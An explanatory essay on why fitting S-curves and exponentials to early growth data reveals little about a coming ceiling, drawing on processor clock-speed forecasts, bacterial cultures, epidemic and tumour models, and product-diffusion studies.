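# Whether Fitting Trends to Growth Data Can Reveal Approaching Saturation

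## What does it mean for growth to approach a limit?

Trend fitting means drawing a curve through past measurements of a quantity and extending it into the future. Forecasters use it for populations, epidemics, oil production, sales of new products and computing hardware. Many such quantities grow by a roughly steady percentage for years and then grow more slowly because something they depend on runs short. While growth still looks steady, it is hard to tell when it will slow.

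Computer chips are a well-documented case. For several decades up to the early 2000s, the performance of a single processor core doubled about every two years, according to the National Academies' *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012). Much of the gain came from clock frequency, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. Gelsinger's *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) reported that the frequency of Intel's leading processors had almost doubled every 24 months during the 1990s.

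There were reasons to be cautious about predicting either a limit or continued growth. Frequency had flattened in the mid-1980s, then risen again after manufacturers switched to a different type of transistor circuit. In 1989 Intel had extended 20 years of trend data to forecast processors of over 250 megahertz for 2000, which proved far too low. But Gelsinger also calculated that future chips would draw a "prohibitively large" amount of electrical power if the trends in transistor count, chip size, voltage and frequency all continued. The Register (2001) reported his remark that nobody wants to carry a nuclear reactor onto a plane in a laptop. He still predicted processors running at 20 to 30 gigahertz in 2010. The semiconductor industry's 2001 road map, whose figures Kahng (2002) reproduced, projected about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016.

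Neither forecast came true. By the time the National Research Council published *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), clock frequency had stalled, mainly because of power, and a 4.7-gigahertz chip was a probable exception. Gelsinger had identified power as the obstacle about three years before gains in processor performance began to weaken in about 2004. He based this on a calculation about power, not on the frequency trend, but his frequency forecast was still wrong.

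Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem. They have fitted exponential, accelerating and saturating curves to the same data, such as the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Which curve holds determines how soon AI reaches a given level of ability and how long developers and governments have to prepare.

### Exponential and logistic growth

The relative growth rate of a quantity is its growth per unit of time divided by its current size. Growth is exponential when this rate stays constant. With y for the size, y' for the growth per unit of time and k for the constant rate, the equation is

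y' = ky

and its solution is y(t) = y(0)e^(kt). The doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double at its current relative growth rate, equals the natural logarithm of 2 divided by k, or about 0.69/k. A quantity that doubles every 24 months therefore has a k of about 0.35 per year, and it multiplies by 32 in ten years.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the solution gives ln y = ln y(0) + kt, so exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope k. A downward bend means the relative growth rate has fallen. On an ordinary scale this change is easy to miss, because the quantity may still grow by more each year than the year before.

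Logistic growth needs one more factor:

y' = ky(1 - y/L)

L is the ceiling, the level at which growth stops, which biologists often call the carrying capacity. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As y rises, the relative growth rate falls linearly, reaching zero at the ceiling. But the absolute growth, the amount added per unit of time, increases at first because there is more to grow from. It peaks at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve is at half the ceiling. After that it shrinks, and y approaches L without reaching it.

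| Size, as a share of the ceiling | Relative growth rate, as a share of its initial value | Absolute growth, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 36% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |

Suppose the doubling time starts at 24 months. When the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time is still under 27 months, a change that ordinary measurement error could hide. The inflection point is then a little over six years away.

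The logistic curve is one of many S-curves, or sigmoids, which first accelerate and then slow towards a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the general equation as y' = kH(y)y. The damping function H is the fraction of the initial relative growth rate that remains at size y. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, L. For logistic growth H is 1 - y/L, but it can take many other shapes. If H stays at 1 for a long time and then drops steeply, growth is exponential until late and ends abruptly. The shape of H also determines where the inflection point falls. On the Gompertz curve, another popular S-curve, it comes at about 37% of the ceiling.

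### Three kinds of limit

Some growth draws on a stock that runs out. Meadows (2008), in *Thinking in Systems*, models an oil company that reinvests its profits in drilling equipment, so that extraction grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. The oil field would last 200 years at the initial rate of extraction, but extraction peaks after about 40 because each further barrel is harder to get out, and by year 50 the business no longer covers its costs. A field twice as large delays the peak by only about 14 years, or one doubling time, because under exponential growth each doubling period uses about as much as all the earlier periods together. Yearly extraction in this model rises, peaks and falls without leveling off, while the total extracted to date follows an S-curve.

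Crowding, by contrast, causes a reversible slowdown. Meadows describes a dense fish population in which reproduction is close to zero because food and habitat are short. If fishing thins the population, the remaining fish breed faster again. The logistic equation fits this situation, in which each addition makes the next one a little harder and the population settles at a ceiling.

An input that arrives at a fixed rate may also limit growth. *Transition from exponential to linear photoautotrophic growth changes the physiology of Synechocystis* (Schuurmans, Matthijs and Hellingwerf, 2017) describes a culture of bacteria that live on light. At first every cell gets enough light and the culture grows exponentially. Once the culture is dense enough to absorb all the incoming light, extra cells cannot increase the total absorbed, so growth becomes linear, with the culture adding the same amount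 every hour.

To test this explanation, Schuurmans and colleagues kept some cultures under constant light and increased the light for others as their density rose. The cultures with increasing light kept growing exponentially and never entered the linear phase. When the experimenters cut off the carbon dioxide, growth levelled off regardless of the light. Light therefore controlled how fast the cultures grew, while the carbon supply determined when growth stopped. *A parametric logistic equation with light flux and medium concentration* describes a similar division in microalgae, where the growth rate depended on the light and the accumulated mass depended on the initial concentration of the nutrient medium.

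In its simplest form, growth on a capped supply follows y' = ky until the cap takes effect and y' = c afterwards, where c is a constant. The relative growth rate is then c/y, which falls towards zero as y increases. But y still has no ceiling, and it will eventually pass any given level if the supply lasts. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and the first three after the change take about 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 times the old doubling time.

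A forecast that growth will slow is therefore different from a forecast that it will stop. Suppose the relative growth rates of two quantities have both fallen to half their initial values. If one is growing logistically, it is at half its ceiling and will never complete another doubling, whereas one growing linearly on a capped supply will keep doubling at lengthening intervals. Both curves bend downward on a logarithmic plot. Schuurmans and colleagues plot the same schematic growth curve on logarithmic and ordinary scales and find the linear phase much clearer on the ordinary scale. They add that biologists often lump the exponential and linear phases together as the "log phase".

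A capped supply of an input imposes a ceiling on a quantity that needs the input just to stay at its current level. A processor draws power for as long as it runs, and it draws more at a higher frequency, so a cap on power also caps frequency. Similarly, a yearly fish catch cannot stay above the rate at which the fish replace themselves. But a ceiling on one quantity does not necessarily stop a related one from growing. The National Research Council recounts that when power became the main constraint on single processors, designers put several lower-power processors on one chip.

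### Describing, detecting and foreseeing

People who fit curves to growth data may be doing any of three things, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

Describing past growth is easier than forecasting it. The forecaster chooses a type of curve and adjusts its constants to fit the measurements closely. Sandberg and colleagues call this backcasting, and they warn that a forecast deserves less confidence. A forecast is a fit to incomplete data, and the missing data all lie in the future, so they are not a random sample. Gelsinger's 24-month doubling was a sound description of the 1990s, and it remained one after frequency stalled.

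Detecting a slowdown means establishing that the relative growth rate has already dropped. This takes enough measurements after the change to rule out a chance dip, so a slowdown can only be detected some time after it begins. Detecting one also doesn't show what growth will do next. Frequency growth did slow in the mid-1980s, but an engineer who concluded from this that frequency had reached its ceiling would have been wrong.

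Foreseeing a slowdown means predicting when it will happen before it appears in the data. At that point the relative growth rate has not measurably changed, so the forecaster has to learn about the damping function or the limiting factor (the input whose scarcity sets the speed or the end of growth) from facts outside the growth data, such as the size of the oil field, the light entering the flask or the power a chip can draw. Sandberg and colleagues show that for some S-curves, early growth carries no information about the ceiling, however exact the measurements.

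### When data can fix a ceiling

The constants in a growth equation, such as k and L, are its parameters. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data available determine its value precisely enough to be useful.

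A laboratory cell culture illustrates both. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, write its growth as

C' = rC(1 - C/K) - δC

where C is the density of cells, r the rate at which they multiply, δ the rate at which they die, and K the level at which multiplication would cease. Their example has r = 0.45 and δ = 0.15 per hour, and K = 3,900 cells per square millimetre. The equation then reduces to ordinary logistic growth with an initial relative growth rate of r - δ = 0.30 and a ceiling of K(1 - δ/r) = 2,600. But r = 0.60, δ = 0.30 and K = 5,200 give 0.30 and 2,600 as well, and so exactly the same curve. No count of the cells, however precise, can separate the two cases, so r, δ and K are structurally non-identifiable. An experimenter who wants them must measure something else, for instance the deaths.

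The net growth rate and the effective ceiling of 2,600 are structurally identifiable, meaning that perfect data would determine both. They may not be practically identifiable from noisy early data. If the culture starts at 100 cells per square millimetre, logistic growth brings it to about 133 after an hour, while purely exponential growth at the same initial rate would bring it to 135. The measurement error in the example has a standard deviation of 20, so a single reading at that stage cannot show whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

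More measurements improve the estimate of a limit, but slowly. In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) proved that several generalised versions of the logistic equation are structurally identifiable from perfect counts of new cases. When Karami and colleagues added realistic noise to simulated epidemics from one such model, the final size of the epidemic was the least well-constrained parameter, and data from before the peak barely constrained it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same for ordinary logistic growth, where data from the early and middle stages identify the ceiling only to within an extremely wide range.

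## How much does early growth reveal about the ceiling?

Early growth reveals little about the ceiling, even when the true curve is logistic. A quantity that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only about 5% smaller than it would have been with no ceiling. For other S-curves, the early data can contain no information about the ceiling.

### The trace a ceiling leaves

The logistic equation, y' = ky(1 - y/L), is easier to handle when written for 1/y. Since 1/y changes by -y'/y² per unit of time, the equation becomes

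(1/y)' = -k(1/y - 1/L)

The gap between 1/y and 1/L therefore shrinks exponentially at the rate k. Call this gap 1/E. If 1/E shrinks exponentially at the rate k, then E grows exponentially at the same rate, and

1/y = 1/E + 1/L

Early on, 1/L is negligible next to 1/E, so y almost equals E, the initial exponential that y would have kept following without a ceiling.

Now let f = y/L, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. Multiplying the last equation by y gives 1 = y/E + f, or

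y = (1 - f)E

At 5% of its ceiling, a logistic curve lies exactly 5% below its initial exponential. Its relative growth rate, k(1 - f), has also fallen by 5%.

To see how strongly the data depend on the ceiling, keep E fixed and change L slightly. The result is

dy/y = f × dL/L

For a small change in the ceiling L, the percentage change in the latest value y is f times the percentage change in L. When y is at 5% of the ceiling, a ceiling 1% higher would make y 0.05% higher. For a large change, the equation for 1/y gives the exact answer. When f is 5%, 1/L is 5% of 1/y. Doubling L halves 1/L, so 1/y falls by 2.5% and y rises by 2.6%.

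| Share of ceiling reached | Rise in latest value if the ceiling were twice as high | Rise in latest value if there were no ceiling | Initial doubling times left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| 12.5% | 6.7% | 14% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 14% | 33% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 33% | 100% | 0 |

These figures assume that k never changes for any other reason. In practice it may well drift by a few per cent because prices, funding or weather change, and a drift of that size looks the same as the first effect of a ceiling.

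### A quantity that doubles every 4.3 months

Suppose a quantity grows logistically with an initial doubling time of 4.3 months and has now reached one eighth of its ceiling. Its relative growth rate has fallen by 12.5%, so its doubling time is now 4.9 months. If f is the fraction of the ceiling reached, the ratio f/(1 - f) grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. The ratio is now 1/7 and will be 1 at the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. This sevenfold increase takes 2.8 of the initial doubling times, or about 12 months.

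During those 12 months the quantity will quadruple, whereas growth at the initial rate would multiply it by seven. In the following 12 months it will less than double, reaching seven times its present size, while the initial rate would have taken it to 49 times. Growth has slowed by 12.5% today, but a forecast that assumes the initial rate will be seven times too high in two years.

Even the 12.5% will be hard to see, because nobody observes the initial exponential and an analyst has to estimate it from the same data that contain the slowdown. Over the past 12 months the quantity has grown from 2% to 12.5% of its ceiling, a factor of 6.25 instead of the seven it would have reached at its initial growth rate. An exponential fitted to that year alone has a doubling time of about 4.6 months, between the initial and current values. The fitted growth rate absorbs the average slowdown and the fitted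 level absorbs the accumulated shortfall, which leaves only the change in growth rate during the year to detect. That change has little visible effect, since a suitable exponential stays within about 1.3% of the true curve throughout the year. With two years of data, the largest discrepancy is still only 2.6%.

Telling one ceiling from another is harder still. If the true curve is logistic, doubling its ceiling and readjusting its growth rate and level gives a curve that stays within about 0.6% of it over the same year. Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Algorithms and Figures from Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, call this parameter compensation, where a change in one constant makes up for a change in another, so the data cannot determine either.

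More readings help, but the analyst would need more than 700 to detect the bend at two standard errors, assuming they are spread evenly over the year and each has an independent error of 10% of its value. A year later, at the inflection point, about 50 readings from the latest year would be enough, but the growth rate would already have halved.

### Growth that slows without warning

All of this assumes a logistic curve, on which growth starts to slow, however slightly, from the beginning. Sandberg and colleagues reach a stronger result by dropping that assumption. In their general equation, y' = kH(y)y, let the damping function be

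H(y) = min(1, 2 - 2y/L)

which means the smaller of 1 and 2 - 2y/L. Up to half the ceiling H equals 1, and growth is exactly exponential. Beyond that point H falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the ceiling.

Two such curves with the same starting size and the same k, but with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000, both obey y' = ky until the quantity reaches 500, so they are identical up to that point. Measurements taken below 500 are therefore equally probable under either ceiling, no matter how many there are or how exact they are. If the analyst thought the two ceilings equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after these measurements. The data can only exclude ceilings below twice the largest size seen so far, and even that requires knowing the shape of H.

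On this curve, L is structurally non-identifiable from data below L/2. It becomes identifiable once growth has passed that point, but L/2 is also the inflection point, so absolute growth peaks just as relative growth begins to slow. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the quantity reaches one eighth of its ceiling 8.6 months before the inflection point, and its relative growth has not slowed at all by then. It goes from the inflection point to 90% of the ceiling in under seven months, compared with nearly 14 on the logistic curve.

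The same construction works with H flat up to 90% of the ceiling instead of 50%. The argument also doesn't depend on the sharp corner in H. If H fell by one part in a million before the halfway mark, perfect data would reveal the ceiling, but no real measurements would.

A flat H is also physically plausible. In the light-limited bacterial cultures that Schuurmans and colleagues studied, every cell had enough light until the culture became dense, so the early growth rate gave no indication of how much light was coming in. Similarly, if the first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts who differ from everyone else, their purchases don't show how many other people will want it.

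Because H(y) = y'/(ky), perfect growth data determine H at every size the quantity has already passed, but not at larger sizes, which include the ceiling.

### What the logistic assumption adds

Within the logistic family the situation looks much better. A logistic curve has three constants, and three exact points generally fix them all, as Sandberg and colleagues note. For three readings at equal intervals, with u₁, u₂ and u₃ standing for 1/y at each, the ceiling follows from

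1/L = (u₁u₃ - u₂²)/(u₁ + u₃ - 2u₂)

Readings of 12.346, 24.390 and 47.619 give a ceiling of 1,000, even though the last is less than 5% of that. But small errors in the readings change the result greatly. If the middle reading is 1% too high, the calculated ceiling is about 390. If it is 1% too low, the result is negative, because percentage growth then rises across the three points and no ceiling fits them.

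*Why not teach ecology using the simpler Verhulst form* prefers the older form of the logistic equation, in which the relative growth rate is r - αy and the ceiling is r/α. This form helps to explain why early estimates of the ceiling are fragile. Early in the growth, α has hardly any visible effect, so its estimate may be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives unstable results. Suppose an analyst estimates α/r at 0.001, with a margin of 0.0008 either way. The ceiling then lies between about 560 and 5,000. With a margin of 0.001, the range starts at 500 and has no upper limit.

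Better measurements would fix this fragility if growth were known to be logistic, but they cannot justify choosing a logistic curve. That choice assumes that H is a straight line, and the fit extends the line from the sizes already observed to the size where H reaches zero. If growth has slowed by 5% at a size of 50, a straight line puts the ceiling at 1,000. The Richards curve, a common generalisation of the logistic, has H = 1 - (y/L)^β, where the exponent β sets the shape. The same 5% slowdown implies a ceiling of 224 with β = 2 and 20,000 with β = 1/2. At a size of 25, growth would have slowed by 1.3% with β = 2, 2.5% with the straight line (β = 1) and 3.5% with β = 1/2. To choose between the three shapes from the data, the analyst would need to measure the growth rate to better than a percentage point.

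The assumption can also produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose growth follows the flat-then-falling H and has almost reached half its ceiling. A logistic curve with the true ceiling would have lost nearly half its relative growth rate by this point. The data show no loss, so a logistic fit rules out the true ceiling and gives a much higher estimate. Collecting more data narrows the uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

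Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, demonstrated a similar failure with simulated cell cultures. They generated cell densities from a Richards curve with β = 2, starting from several initial densities, and fitted an ordinary logistic curve to each set. The fits were excellent, and each gave a precise estimate of the initial growth rate. But the estimates varied strongly with starting density, even though the true rate was the same in every culture. A biologist comparing the cultures would have wrongly concluded that the cells differed. Because these cultures grew to their ceiling, the data determined the ceiling, and assuming the wrong curve distorted the estimated growth rate. Early data determine the growth rate instead, so an error in the assumed shape mainly distorts the estimated ceiling.

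Letting β vary doesn't fully solve the problem. Browning and colleagues point out that changes in β and the growth rate can then offset each other, and that the true H may not be a Richards curve. They instead allow H to be any reasonably smooth curve that starts at 1 and ends at 0. They give each candidate a prior, its probability before considering the data, and centre these priors on the logistic straight line. In their simulations, this gave more accurate estimates of the constants and a more realistic range of uncertainty. If an analyst applied the method to early growth, the data would constrain H at small sizes and the prior would determine nearly all the rest of the curve, so the estimated ceiling would rightly be very uncertain.

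### Which readings carry the information

Fisher information measures how much a set of readings can reveal about a constant. It is larger when the probability of the readings changes more sharply with the constant, and its inverse sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. Suppose the initial exponential is already known and every reading has the same error, with standard deviation σ. The sensitivity formula above can be rewritten as dy = f² × dL, so a reading at fraction f of the ceiling contributes Fisher information of f⁴/σ² about the ceiling. One reading at the inflection point (f = 0.5) therefore provides as much information about the ceiling as 10,000 readings at f = 0.05.

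Daly and colleagues calculated the Fisher information for a simulated logistic curve that rose from near zero to its ceiling over 30 units of time. Readings from the first 10 units were sensitive to the growth rate but largely insensitive to the ceiling, and the reverse was true of readings after 20 units. They confirmed this pattern by estimating the growth rate and the ceiling from simulated readings in different parts of the curve.

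*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* shows how the two constants interact. Its simulations use values from a real coral reef regrowing after damage, with a growth rate of 0.91 per year and a ceiling at which coral covers about 80% of the area. Each simulated reading has an error of 2.3 percentage points. The extremely wide range for the ceiling came from 15 readings at 2.74 years and 15 at 6.84 years, with the starting size known exactly. By the logistic formula, the reef was at about 10% of its ceiling at the first time and 83% at the second, so half the readings came from well past the inflection point.

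These later readings were not enough because a slow-growing reef with a high ceiling looks much like a faster-growing one with a lower ceiling. Lowering the growth rate by 0.05 per year and raising the ceiling from 80% to 87% of the area leaves the expected reading at 6.84 years unchanged. It lowers the expected reading at 2.74 years by only 0.9 percentage points, well under half the error of a single measurement. The estimate was much better when the same number of readings included some from 10.95 years, by which time growth had practically stopped.

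In the same simulations, readings from only the middle and late stages were not enough to determine both the growth rate and the starting size. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) contains a proof for the extreme case, in which a microbial population fluctuates randomly around its ceiling. A tally of how often each population size occurs determines the ceiling and the strength of the fluctuations, but it contains zero Fisher information about the growth rate, however long the record. Estimating the growth rate requires the order of the readings, which shows how quickly the population returns after a disturbance.

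### Constant and proportional errors

How hard it is to see a ceiling also depends on whether the measurement error grows with the quantity measured. The error may be constant (additive noise), like that of a scale accurate to a gram whatever it weighs, or proportional to the quantity (multiplicative noise), like that of a count that is typically off by 10%.

Armstrong, one of Sandberg's co-authors, compares the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(-x)) with the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x) in *estimating logistic curves*. The logistic curve has a ceiling at 1 and an inflection point at x = 0, while the exponential has neither. The two are hard to tell apart on an ordinary plot that stops at the inflection point.

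| x | Logistic curve | Exponential | Gap | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 1.79 |
| -3 | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.017 | 1.36 |
| -2 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.009 | 1.08 |
| -1 | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.013 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.010 | 1.02 |

Armstrong chose the constants 0.51 and 0.69 to minimize the largest absolute gap between the curves, which is 0.018. If the error is a constant 0.05, a tenth of the value at the inflection point, no single reading can separate the curves. Armstrong calculated how many readings an analyst would need to lower the probability of the wrong curve, on average, from 1/2 to at most 1/16. The minimum is 14 if the readings stop at the inflection point, 38 if they stop at a third of the ceiling, and 69 if they stop at a quarter. Each comparison uses the exponential that best matches the curve up to the stopping point.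 These figures assume independent errors and readings taken where the curves differ most, so a real analyst would need more.

On a logarithmic plot the resemblance disappears. At x = -4 the exponential is nearly twice as high as the logistic curve, and its relative growth rate is 0.69, compared with 0.98 for the logistic. With proportional errors of around 10%, one reading there is enough to tell the two apart. The comparison therefore shows that the curves are hard to distinguish under constant error, but this result doesn't carry over to proportional error.

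The problem is still hard when error is proportional, because a different exponential then comes closest to the logistic. Between x = -4 and x = 0, the curve 0.56e^(0.83x) stays within 13% of the logistic. In relative terms, this is much smaller than the largest discrepancy in Armstrong's comparison, and it is close to the error of a single reading. The gap shrinks quickly if the data stop earlier, as in the example with the 4.3-month doubling time, where it is 1.3%.

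With proportional error, the Fisher information a reading provides about the logarithm of the ceiling is proportional to f² instead of f⁴. One reading at the inflection point provides as much information as 100 readings at 5% of the ceiling, compared with 10,000 under constant error. Early readings also help indirectly by establishing the initial exponential from which the analyst measures any shortfall, which they can barely do under constant error. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook added a constant error of 0.05 to points from the same logistic curve, and the fitting software could not determine the ceiling from data that stopped at or before the inflection point.

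Researchers usually fit growth curves by least squares, using either the original values or their logarithms. Using the original values treats the error as constant, so the largest and latest readings dominate the fit. Using logarithms treats the error as proportional to the reading and gives the earliest readings equal weight. If the error is actually constant, taking logarithms magnifies the noise in the smallest readings. This distorts the early trend, which can make growth appear to slow when it hasn't or hide a real slowdown.

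Both methods also assume that the errors are independent, so that they average out over many readings. Suppose a statistical office changes its counting method halfway through a series, and every later reading is 10% too low. This error is about as large as the shortfall that a logistic curve shows at a tenth of its ceiling, and taking more readings with the new method will not remove it.

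## What goes wrong when S-curves are fitted too early?

An S-curve fitted only to data from before the inflection point tends to put the inflection point and the ceiling too close to the latest data. Otherwise, it often gives a ceiling that is far too high, or no ceiling at all. Researchers have measured these errors by fitting curves to simulated data with a known ceiling and to complete records with the later data left out.

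### An inflection point that keeps moving

Sandberg and colleagues simulated the spread of a contagion and refitted an S-curve as the data came in. Until the spread reached its true inflection point, the fitted curve put that point close to the date of the forecast, so growth always seemed about to peak. The fitted ceiling tended towards twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same error, because the inflection point comes at half the ceiling.

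A small example shows how random errors produce such ceilings. Suppose a quantity with no ceiling doubles between readings, so the true values are 100, 200 and 400. The first two readings are exact and the third is slightly wrong. If r is the third reading divided by 400, the three-point formula for the logistic curve gives a ceiling of 100/(1 - r).

| Error in the third reading | Third reading | Fitted ceiling | Ceiling divided by third reading |
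|---|---|---|---|
| -20% | 320 | 500 | 1.6 |
| -15% | 340 | 667 | 2.0 |
| -10% | 360 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| -5% | 380 | 2,000 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 400 | infinite | - |
| +5% | 420 | none | - |

A downward error in the third reading looks like the start of saturation, while an equal upward error leaves no logistic curve that passes through the points. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, half of all fits give a ceiling, and half of those ceilings are below about 1,500. An analyst who discards the other fits as failures will find a ceiling every time, even though the quantity has none.

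More readings average out some of the noise, but the data still rule out low ceilings more easily than high ones. If the ceiling were well below twice the current level, absolute growth would already have fallen, and the data would usually show it. A much higher ceiling would barely affect the data so far. When a fit shows bending, its estimated ceiling therefore tends to be near the lowest the data allow, and that minimum rises as the quantity grows.

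Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, describes the same bias from experience, after an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits over 22 years. Whatever program he used, the fitted curve flattened as early and as low as the procedure allowed, and noisier data made this worse. He compensates by running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. This raises the estimate, as it should, but the size of the correction depends on his choice of weights, and one of his forecasts was still 18% too low ten years later.

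The bias also appears when the simulated growth isn't logistic. In the 2015 Ebola challenge, forecasters had to predict synthetic outbreaks generated by a detailed model of individual people. *Using phenomenological models for forecasting the 2015 Ebola challenge* (Pell et al., 2018) reports that the logistic equation consistently underestimated the epidemic's final size and predicted its peak too early.

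### Fits that never settle

Fitting software searches for the constants that minimise the squared errors, and on early data it may not find them. In Cook's exercise, which used 16 random readings at a time from a curve with a ceiling of 1, the search failed after 800 attempts when the readings stopped at or before the inflection point. When the readings continued until the curve reached 88% of its ceiling, the search succeeded, but the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. Readings up to 95% of the ceiling narrowed the range to between 0.90 and 1.18. Taking more readings also narrowed the range of estimates when the search succeeded, but the search still failed when the readings stopped at or before the inflection point.

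The search for a best-fitting S-curve can fail even when the software works correctly, because a best fit may not exist. Jukić and Scitovski (2003), in *Solution of the least-squares problem for logistic function*, worked out the conditions that data must meet for a best-fitting logistic curve to exist. If the readings curve upwards at least as strongly as an exponential, each increase in the ceiling improves the fit, so no finite ceiling is best. An analyst could make the search stop by setting an upper limit on the ceiling, but the estimated ceiling would then equal that limit.

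### Five readings and a convenient prior

A prior is a more flexible way to constrain the estimated ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested a Bayesian method, which combines a prior with the data, on a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1. They ran 500 trials, each using five readings from before the inflection point, with noise of 0.05. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the method also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate.

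The average of 1.04 could mean that an analyst who knows the growth rate can locate the ceiling well from five early readings, or that the readings hardly changed the prior. The prior for the ceiling ran from 0 to 2, so its mean was already 1, which was the true ceiling in every trial. An analyst who ignored the readings and reported the prior mean would have been exactly right every time.

At a quarter of the ceiling, the second explanation is more plausible. Even if the initial exponential is known exactly, raising the ceiling from 1 to 2 would raise a reading there by only about 0.036, which is less than the noise. The prior also excluded ceilings above 2, which early readings do little to rule out. With a prior from 0 to 10, the same readings would probably have given a much higher average. A better test would put the true ceiling away from the middle of the prior, for example at 0.6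 or 1.6, and check whether the estimates moved with it.

The 0.88 is stronger evidence because in this case the readings moved the average away from a starting value that happened to be correct. It is consistent with a faster growth rate and a lower ceiling offsetting each other in the fit.

### Ceilings that follow the data

Market researchers met this problem in the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. If N is the number of people who have bought the product so far, the model is

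N' = (p + qN/m)(m - N)

where m is the ceiling, the total number who will ever buy. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier buyers influence them. With p at zero this is the logistic equation, with q as the initial relative growth rate.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that published estimates of the ceiling, m, were often close to the number of buyers in the last period observed. They refitted the model to data on 12 innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimated q fell by about 10%. At that ratio, doubling the number of buyers would raise the estimated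 ceiling by about 40%.

A market's ceiling might really rise as the population increases or prices fall. To separate this from statistical bias, Van den Bulte and Lilien generated data from the Bass model with a fixed ceiling. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts, even though the fitted model was exactly right. In conditions typical of marketing data, the fit could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The bias depended on the noise, the number of readings and how far the last reading was from the true ceiling. They also fitted more flexible models to data on six innovations, in case the Bass model was too simple, but the extra parameters made the drift larger.

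The drift does not always go in this direction. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found opposite patterns in the estimates depending on the true curve's skew, or how unevenly growth is spread before and after its peak. A forecaster therefore cannot correct for the bias by adding a fixed percentage to every fitted ceiling.

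Because the estimated ceiling shifts with the data, it is also hard to judge how reliable a fit is. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, derived a rule of thumb from some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the readings cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each has an error below 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. This is more encouraging than Cook's result, but Cook's error was constant in size, so it was a much larger share of the early readings.

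To apply the rule, a forecaster must know that the readings cover half the curve. Before growth slows, the only evidence for this is usually the fit itself. Early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, so the readings seem to cover half the curve even when the quantity is at a twentieth of its true ceiling. The forecaster would then report a 20% margin for an estimate that is a tenth of the true value.

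### Close fits and poor forecasts

Trying many types of curve and keeping the one that fits best may not avoid these errors. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, sorted 29 models from the literature into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then tested on simulated data whether an analyst could choose between the models by how closely they fitted and how stable they were. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the best single one. Combined forecasts also tended to outperform the individual models that went into them.

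In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Meade and Islam conclude that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and they recommend using short-term forecasts to test whether a model is appropriate. Such a test can catch a model that is already going wrong, but it is little help in estimating the ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings can nearly coincide over a short period.

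Measurements of tumours in mice show that a model can describe growth well but predict it poorly. In *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* (2014), Benzekry, Lamont and colleagues compared nine growth models on lung tumours in 20 mice and breast tumours in 34. They fitted each model first to the complete growth curves and then to only the first few readings, counting a forecast as successful if it came within three standard deviations of measurement error.

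The generalised logistic model, also called the Richards curve, had the smallest errors on the complete curves in both groups but the lowest average success rate in forecasting. Its three adjustable constants let it match chance variation in the first five readings, so it often levelled off far too early.

The Gompertz curve, which has only two adjustable constants in this version, was less prone to this. It still predicted the later growth of only 9 of the 20 lung tumours from five readings, which was the joint best result. Most of its failures came from extending an initial slowdown too strongly, so the tumour grew well past the forecast. All the models in the study tended to underestimate tumour size.

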